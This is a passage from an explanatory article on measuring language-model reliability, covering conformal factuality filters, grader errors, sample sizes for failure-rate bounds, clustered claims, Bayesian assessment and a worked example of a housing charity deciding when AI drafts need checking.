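The guarantee covers whatever the calibration labels define as an error. Mohri and Hashimoto accepted subjective statements and rejected unverifiable ones. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) accepts only supported claims, so even an irrelevant one counts as a failure. If an evaluator labeled only major errors as wrong, the same procedure would guarantee answers without major errors. Cherian and colleagues describe a version that tolerates up to three errors per answer.

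Labeling mistakes affect the threshold. If the grader wrongly rejects a high-scoring correct claim, that answer's threshold rises and the filter becomes stricter. Even a small rise can cause the filter to remove correct claims. In an example from *IntroConformal* (2026), which applies the method to image descriptions, the filter removed the true claim that there was a wine glass on the table because it scored 0.927, just below the threshold of 0.940.

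Missed errors are more dangerous because they lower the filter's threshold. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026), which filters answers combined from several models, estimates that its labels miss about one unsupported claim in three. Suppose each bad answer contains one error and the grader misses a third of errors at random. If the filter appears to leave errors in 10% of answers, the true rate is 15%. Even careful graders may label the same claim differently, and so disagree about what the guarantee promises. When Chen and colleagues checked 200 claims, two graduate students gave the same label to only 73% of them, and the team's automatic grader agreed with each student on about 77%.

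Having people label the calibration answers would avoid depending on an automatic grader, but labeling every claim in 99 answers of 50 claims each means checking 4,950 claims. They can check fewer by starting with the highest-scoring claim in each answer, working down, and stopping at the first wrong one, since its score is the answer's threshold.

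## How much testing supports a figure, and how should it be reported?

A tester who finds no failures in 119 independent answers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 2.5%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 answers without a failure, and any failure raises the number needed. Labeling many claims in each answer adds less information than it seems to, because errors tend to occur together in the same answer. The amount of testing needed depends on how much harm a failure would do, so users should decide the highest failure rate they can accept before they collect any data.

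### Why not just grade whole answers?

To find out how often answers fail, graders can judge the answers to a random sample of real requests against the user's requirement and count the failures. This also lets them fail an answer for leaving something out.

This method still assumes that future requests will resemble the sample, that the answers are independent, and that the verdicts are right. But it doesn't require a model of what happens inside an answer. Few methods are better for a user whose requirement and way of using the AI won't change.

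Claim labels become useful when a user needs a figure that the test didn't measure directly. Suppose 10% of 20-claim answers contain a major error and the user wants 40-claim answers. If the second 20 claims are as accurate as the first, between 10% and 20% of the longer answers will contain a major error, and an estimate of how much errors cluster in the same answers narrows that range. Labels that include severity also let a tester recount the same data under a different requirement, whereas pass-or-fail results for "no error" can't be converted into results for "no major error".

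Rare failures are the other case. Suppose 0.5% of claims are wrong and 2% of those errors are dangerous. A 20-claim answer then has about a 0.2% chance of containing a dangerous error. A test of 100 answers would most likely contain none, and grading only whole answers would show only that the rate is below 3%. But the same test would contain about ten wrong claims, or 0.1 per answer, and multiplying that by 2% gives an estimate close to the true rate. The 2% has to come from a larger collection of errors, though, and may not hold for the answers being tested.

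It makes sense to grade whole answers for the main figure and keep the claim labels to estimate failure rates for lengths and requirements that the test didn't cover. If a model built from the claim labels can't reproduce the failure rate in the tested answers, nobody should use it for untested ones.

### How many answers does a bound require?

If the failure rate is *f*, the chance that *n* independent answers all pass is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the number of passes needed for a 95% upper bound of *f*:

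> *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*), rounded up

This is roughly 3/*f*. If the true failure rate were 2.5% or more, a clean run of 119 answers would happen less than 5% of the time. When some answers fail, the tester needs enough answers that so few failures would be equally surprising:

| Failures found | Answers for a 2.5% bound | Answers for a 1% bound | Answers for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 299 | 2,995 |
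| 1 | 188 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 250 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 308 | 773 | 7,752 |
| 5 | 418 | 1,049 | 10,511 |

The tester has to choose the number of answers in advance. Someone who plans to test 119 answers, but extends the test to 188 after one failure and to 250 after a second, gives the service three chances to pass. A service with a true failure rate of exactly 2.5% would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

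Good services also often fail the smallest test, which requires 119 answers with no failures. A service that fails on 1% of answers has only a 30% chance of passing. A test of 418 answers that allows up to five failures gives the same 2.5% bound, and the same service has about a 76% chance of passing.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to tests for harmful output. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to support claims about a 1% harm rate. But a model with a 0.1% harm rate is 77% as likely to produce a clean result on 520 prompts as a model with a 0.05% rate, so a clean result does little to distinguish them. Kaur examined eight test suites and concluded that they were adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

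The usual way to calculate error bars, taking the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would be misleading here. With no failures the standard error is zero, which would imply that 119 clean answers had proved the service perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known success rates and found that at 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider the exact binomial method, which produced the table above, too cautious for general use. Some excess caution seems reasonable when deciding whether to accept a service, and with no failures it makes little difference. A Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start requires 118 answers instead of 119.

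The bound also applies only to a single answer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticize earlier statistical work on language models for considering only single answers, since people usually care about a run of future tasks. At a failure rate of 2.5%, someone who asks for 50 answers has a 72% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

### What are 1,000 claims worth?

A test of 50 answers with 20 claims each yields 1,000 labels. If errors cluster, those labels carry less information than 1,000 independent ones. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. With *m* claims per answer and an intraclass correlation of ρ,

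> design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ
>
> effective sample size = number of claims / design effect

At ρ = 0.1 the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 1,000 claims give about as much precision as 345 independent ones. If 2% of them are wrong, the 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points, instead of the 0.9 it would be if all 1,000 were independent.

Labeling more claims from the same answer soon adds little information. A formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) implies that observations from one cluster, such as claims from one answer, can never count as more than 1/ρ independent observations, where ρ is the correlation within the cluster. At ρ = 0.1 the limit is ten. Twenty claims from one answer count as 6.9 independent claims, and fifty count as 8.5. A tester with 1,000 labels to assign would do better to label five randomly chosen claims from each of 200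 answers, which is equivalent to about 714 independent claims.

When answers vary in length, people often use the average length for *m*, but this can understate the design effect. If half the answers have 10 claims and half have 90, the average of 50 gives a design effect of 5.9. Weighting each answer by its length gives 9.1, because most of the claims come from the long answers.

The correction can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test's 9,622 questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On the RACE-H reading questions, the standard error rose by only 10%. The most extreme case may be *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice with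 about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Its intraclass correlation was about 0.9, so its several thousand questions were equivalent to about 130 independent ones. When the analysis treated each rule as one observation, none of the four closest pairs of top models differed significantly.

Asking the same question repeatedly also creates clusters. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts. For estimating an overall rate, its 2,400 answers therefore give only as much information as about 407 independent ones. Comparisons between models, however, are more precise when the models answer the same prompts. Repeating questions does reduce the effect of randomness in a model's responses. In an example of Miller's, answering every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, but no number of repeats can cut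 it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

The effective sample size of 345 in the example applies only to the claim-level error rate. For the share of answers that fail, the test still has 50 observations. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) illustrates how effective sample size depends on what is being estimated. The same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

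Repeated verdicts from a grader need the same adjustment. If a model judges a claim five times and its verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, the five votes provide only as much information as about 1.7 independent votes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) recommends calculating this separately for right and wrong items. When the two are mixed, an accurate grader's verdicts correlate simply because they are usually correct, which makes them look redundant.

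Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) now does these calculations from a table of results. However, Miller's clustered standard errors are also too small when there are few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with up to 100 questions, only a Bayesian beta-binomial model gave reliable intervals for clustered data.

### Can testing show very high reliability?

The number of answers needed grows in proportion to the target, so testing alone becomes impractical at some point. In their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. One copy would need about 10 billion hours of testing, or 1.14 million years, before its first expected failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take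 114 years. Reliability growth models didn't make testing practical either. For one experimental program, the model implied that 23 bugs had to be removed and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year from a simple formula. If a system has run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing, and the observer had no earlier information about it, then

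> P(no failure for a further time *t*) = *t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, 10,000 good answers in a row give only an even chance that the next 10,000 will all be good. Claiming much more than that requires strong evidence from another source. The safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, recognizes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

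Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could replace the million years. Language models are fairly easy to test in bulk. Showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about 3 million answers without a failure. At the 8 cents estimated earlier for automatically scoring a short biography, grading them would cost around $240,000, which a large developer could afford.

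But the grader would then be the weak point. If it wrongly failed one good answer in a thousand, people would have 3,000 false alarms to examine. If it never recognized some kind of error, testing millions more answers wouldn't reveal it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made this point about ordinary software. They argued that doubts about the test equipment and the procedure for judging results had become more important because faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

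### What does conservative Bayesian inference add?

Bayesian inference can include other evidence, such as experience with a similar service, through the assessor's beliefs before the test (the *prior*). But few people can honestly specify a whole curve of prior probabilities. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor makes only the few statements they can defend, then reports the least favorable result across all priors consistent with those statements.

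Suppose an assessor wants 95% confidence that an AI service fails on at most 1% of answers, and has some reason to think that the rate is really below 0.1%. In the worst case, the rate is either exactly 0.1% or just over 1%. If the assessor gives the lower range a probability θ, the confidence after *n* answers without a failure is

> θ × 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> / (θ × 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − θ) × 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>)

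An assessor who starts with θ = 90% needs 83 clean answers, one with θ = 50% needs 326, and one with θ = 10% needs 569. The ordinary calculation gives 299 whatever the value of θ. If the assessor will say only that the rate is probably below 1%, no amount of clean testing raises the worst-case confidence, because the rate could be just above or just below 1% and testing couldn't distinguish the two cases.

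Conservative methods can require several times as much testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many uses a program must complete without failure to give 99% confidence in the next 46 uses. A uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, requires 4,602. The conservative method, in which the assessor states only the probabilities that the same prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, requires between about 39,000 and 47,000. After one failure, the uniform prior requires 9,229 uses in total and the conservative method between 52,000 and 63,000. Most of the difference arises because the assessor doesn't specify the prior's shape within each range, so the method shows how much an optimistic figure depends on a shape that nobody can justify.

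It can also take account of doubts about independence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, considered an assessor who allows a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated. As clean results accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. The fall makes sense because a very long perfect run is also what one would see if the tests were too easy, if the grader couldn't recognize failures or, for a language model, if the test questions were in its training data. A tester with thousands of clean results should spend some of the remaining budget on ruling out such explanations.

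### When is the failure rate low enough?

A failure rate becomes useful for a decision when the user compares what a good answer is worth with what a bad one costs. Suppose a good answer is worth 1, a failure that nobody notices costs 20, and not using the model is worth 0. The expected value of an unchecked answer is

> (1 − *f*) × 1 − *f* × 20 = 1 − 21*f*

This is positive only if the failure rate is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%. For any cost *C*, the limit is 1/(1 + *C*).

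Users can also pay for checking. Suppose checking a claim costs 0.015, so that a 20-claim answer costs 0.3, and a check catches 80% of the bad answers, which the user then discards. The expected value becomes

> (1 − *f*) − 0.2*f* × 20 − 0.3 = 0.7 − 5*f*

The best choice is to use the answers unchecked when *f* is below 1.9%, check them when it is between 1.9% and 14%, and do without them when it is above 14%.

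These limits depend heavily on the answer's length and the quality of the check. Checking a 50-claim answer costs 0.75 and is the best choice only at failure rates from 4.7% to 5%. If the checker catches only a fifth of the bad answers, as Cecil and Freedman's readers caught a fifth of the faulty sections, checking a 20-claim answer is never the best choice. Checking only the most important claims may be a better use of the money. Checking five would cost 0.075, and if this caught 70% of the bad answers, it would be better than using the answer unchecked at any failure rate above about 0.5%.

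The expected value depends on the best estimate of *f*, so someone who will use thousands of answers and can tolerate a bad month might reasonably ignore the upper bound. An organization that would have to account for a wrong decision has reason to consider the bound too.

Xingyu Zhao gives a good example of an acceptance rule for a chatbot that handles billing disputes. A company should accept a version only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure in a conversation is below 2.5%. The rule applies to a specified group of customers and a limited period. A conversation ends with an answer, a referral to a person, the customer giving up, or a turn limit. Serious failures include materially wrong advice, disclosing private account information, and reporting that a dispute is resolved when it isn't.

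The 2.5% limit is hypothetical, but it would suit a company that loses 39 times as much from a bad conversation as it gains from a good one. In Zhao's example, the estimate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance, although the true rate may well be below 2.5%. Those figures match about 12 failures in 667 independent conversations. If the estimate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need about 1,400 conversations to bring the upper bound below 2.5%.

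### A worked assessment

Suppose a tenants' advice charity uses a language model to draft answers about deposits, repairs and evictions. (All the data are invented.) It wants to know whether advisers can send the drafts without checking them. Using the costs from the previous example, it sets two conditions in advance for unchecked use. The estimated failure rate must be below 1.9%, because otherwise checking would be worthwhile, and the 95% upper bound must be below 4.8%, so that unchecked use is unlikely to do more harm than good. The charity decides on eviction cases separately because they have short deadlines.

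A draft fails if it contains an error that could change what the tenant does, or omits a deadline that applies to them. In the charity's log, 50% of requests concern deposits, 30% repairs and 20% evictions. The charity draws 1,000 past requests at random in those proportions, at most one per tenant, and runs each in a new chat. The drafts contain 20 claims on average and 35 at most.

For the 800 drafts on deposits and repairs, an automatic grader does the first reading and flags 64. Housing lawyers read all of these and find that 8 really fail. They also read 300 of the other 736, chosen at random, and find one failure that the grader missed. The estimated failure rate is

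> 8/800 + (736/800) × (1/300) = 1.0% + 0.3% = 1.3%

The upper bound has to cover both the failures that the grader flags and those it misses. The charity calculates a 97.5% bound for each, so the chance that either bound is too low is at most 5%. The bounds are 2.0% for flagged failures and 1.8% for missed ones, which add up to 3.8%. If the lawyers had read all 800 drafts and found ten failures, the bound would have been tighter, at 2.1%.

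The lawyers could also miss failures. To test them, the charity had inserted serious errors into 60 extra drafts, and they caught 57. With a sample this small, their true miss rate could be as high as 12%, which would raise the bound to 4.3%. The miss rate would have to be about 20% to push the bound over 4.8%. Real errors may be harder to spot than inserted ones, so the test gives some support for a bound below 4.8% but doesn't prove it.

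The lawyers read all 200 eviction drafts, and 20 fail, so the estimated failure rate is 10%, with an upper bound of about 14%. Advisers can therefore send drafts on deposits and repairs unchecked, but must check every eviction draft. If the charity had looked only at the overall failure rate, about 3%, it might have chosen one rule for all three kinds of request.

The claim count also helps assess a proposal to produce eviction guides of 40 claims. If the extra claims are as accurate as the existing ones, between 10% and 20% of the guides will fail. Checking each guide would cost 0.6, so even at a 10% failure rate the expected value is 1 − 0.6 − 5 × 0.1 = −0.1. The charity should not produce the guides unless a longer guide is worth more to tenants than a short draft.

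It could publish the result as follows:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Users and use | The charity's advisers, drafting replies to tenants, one request per chat |
| Version | Named model version, instructions and search settings, with the test date |
| Request mix | 50% deposits, 30% repairs, 20% evictions |
| Length | 20 claims on average, 35 at most |
| Failure | An error that could change what the tenant does, or a missing deadline |
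| Automatic grader | Caught roughly 77% of failing drafts and passed 93% of good ones (deposits and repairs) |
| Human graders | Caught 57 of 60 inserted errors |
| Deposits and repairs | 800 drafts, estimate 1.3%, 95% upper bound 3.8% (4.3% if lawyers miss 12% of failures) |
| Evictions | 200 drafts, estimate 10%, 95% upper bound 14% |
| Decision | Send deposit and repair drafts unchecked, check all eviction drafts |
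| Expires | After six months, or sooner if the model, instructions, housing law, request mix or typical length changes |

The charity won't see some changes, such as an unannounced update by the model's provider. The lawyers therefore read 30 randomly chosen deposit and repair drafts each month, and two or more failures trigger a new assessment. If the failure rate stays at 1.3%, chance alone will trigger an assessment in about 6% of months. If the rate rises to 10%, the lawyers have an 82% chance of noticing in the first month.
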